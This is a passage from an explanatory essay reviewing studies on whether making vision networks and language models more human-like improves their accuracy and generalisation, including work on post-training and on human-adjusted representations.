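The trade-off can be avoided. Fel and colleagues retrained several networks with an extra penalty for relying on different parts of a picture from those people use. These networks became more human-like and more accurate than versions trained only to classify. This supports the claim that making networks more human-like improves their accuracy on ordinary photographs, but not that it helps them cope with unfamiliar ones. Part of the benefit may have come from directing the networks to the object instead of the background, which might be possible without human judgements.

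*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that as networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, they became better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual areas. Above that level, more accurate networks predicted it less well. EVA-02, which recognised objects more accurately than people, predicted the neurons' activity only as well as a small network from 2019. EVA-G, a model from the same family, beat the average person on LAION-C's unfamiliar distortions. So at least some models that cope well with unfamiliar pictures probably do so by methods unlike those of people or monkeys.

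*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found the opposite, that models which better matched human brain scans also generalised better. The two studies used different recordings and sets of models. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), however, reports that larger models and longer training made vision transformers more accurate but worse at matching people's perception of distorted pictures. Among the 17 additional networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, those that best resisted adversarial changes were no more human-like in their choices. The link between human-likeness and good generalisation therefore depends on what researchers measure and which models they include, and it looks weakest among the most accurate models.

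### Language models trained to reason

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They gave language models the record of each session and measured how much probability the models assigned to what the person did next. In one experiment, people had to decide whether items such as "bloodshed" and "bunkpunk" were English words, and one participant answered that "seaplane" wasn't. A model does well on this measure if it assigns some probability to such mistakes, even though it would do badly on the word test if it made them itself.

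After learning to predict text, models go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions or reason through problems. Post-training nearly always made them worse at predicting people, by an average of 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning training and 0.11 for instruction training. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family, the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same period, the models without post-training got better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts and biases with correct answers.

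Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices, got better at predicting them even in kinds of experiment it had not seen. But this shows only that a model's ability to imitate people can generalise, not that imitating people makes the model better at solving new problems.

Binz and colleagues didn't measure how well the models generalised. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) comes closer. In it, people and models chose their own goals while learning a game. The researchers measured how far each model's and each person's behaviour was from that of the most similar other person. This distance was greater for every model than it typically was for people. Encouraging the models to reason in words raised their learning scores above people's, but most of the differences in behaviour remained.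 GPT-5 did about as well as people on problems unlike those it had practised. GPT-6 Astra beat people on ARC-AGI-3, and in a separate test it wrote its own route-finding programs, which few people would do to get through a maze.

Reasoning can also move a model further from people on tasks without a correct answer. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared the kinds of research idea that people and models propose, on a scale where 0 means the same mix and 1 means no overlap. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before proposing ideas, its distance from people rose from 0.38 to 0.59, because more of its ideas combined existing lines of work. Anyone who wants a wide range of ideas might prefer the more human mix, but this result isn't evidence that the model generalised better or worse.

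These studies are evidence against the idea that a language model has to become more human-like to handle new problems. They don't rule out that it would help, because none of them made a model more human-like and then tested it on unfamiliar problems, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with vision models.

### Other reasons to want human-likeness

Some uses require a model to resemble people whether or not this improves its generalisation. Binz and colleagues want to simulate patients for trainee psychiatrists, pupils for people designing lessons, and the public's response to a new policy. Simulated pupils are useful only if they make the mistakes real pupils make and vary as real pupils do. But *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* found that models' judgements of the same case nearly always varied less than people's.

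For an assistant or a diagnostic system, sharing people's categories is more useful than sharing their mistakes. Google DeepMind (2025), where several of Muttenthaler's colleagues work, presents the odd-one-out research as a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy" AI. Some of the results support this. After the adjustment, models were more uncertain about the choices that people took longer to make. In another test, 49 people rated pairs of pictures on which the human-adjusted and unadjusted versions of a model disagreed most. All 49 gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the adjusted version scored as more alike.

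That is good evidence that the model's categories had moved closer to people's, but weaker evidence that users would find the model more predictable, because nobody in the test had to predict what it would do. Researchers could test this directly by showing users some of a model's answers, asking them to guess where it would go wrong next, and comparing how accurately they guessed for the adjusted and original versions. The adjusted version could be easier to predict even on tests where its accuracy hadn't improved.
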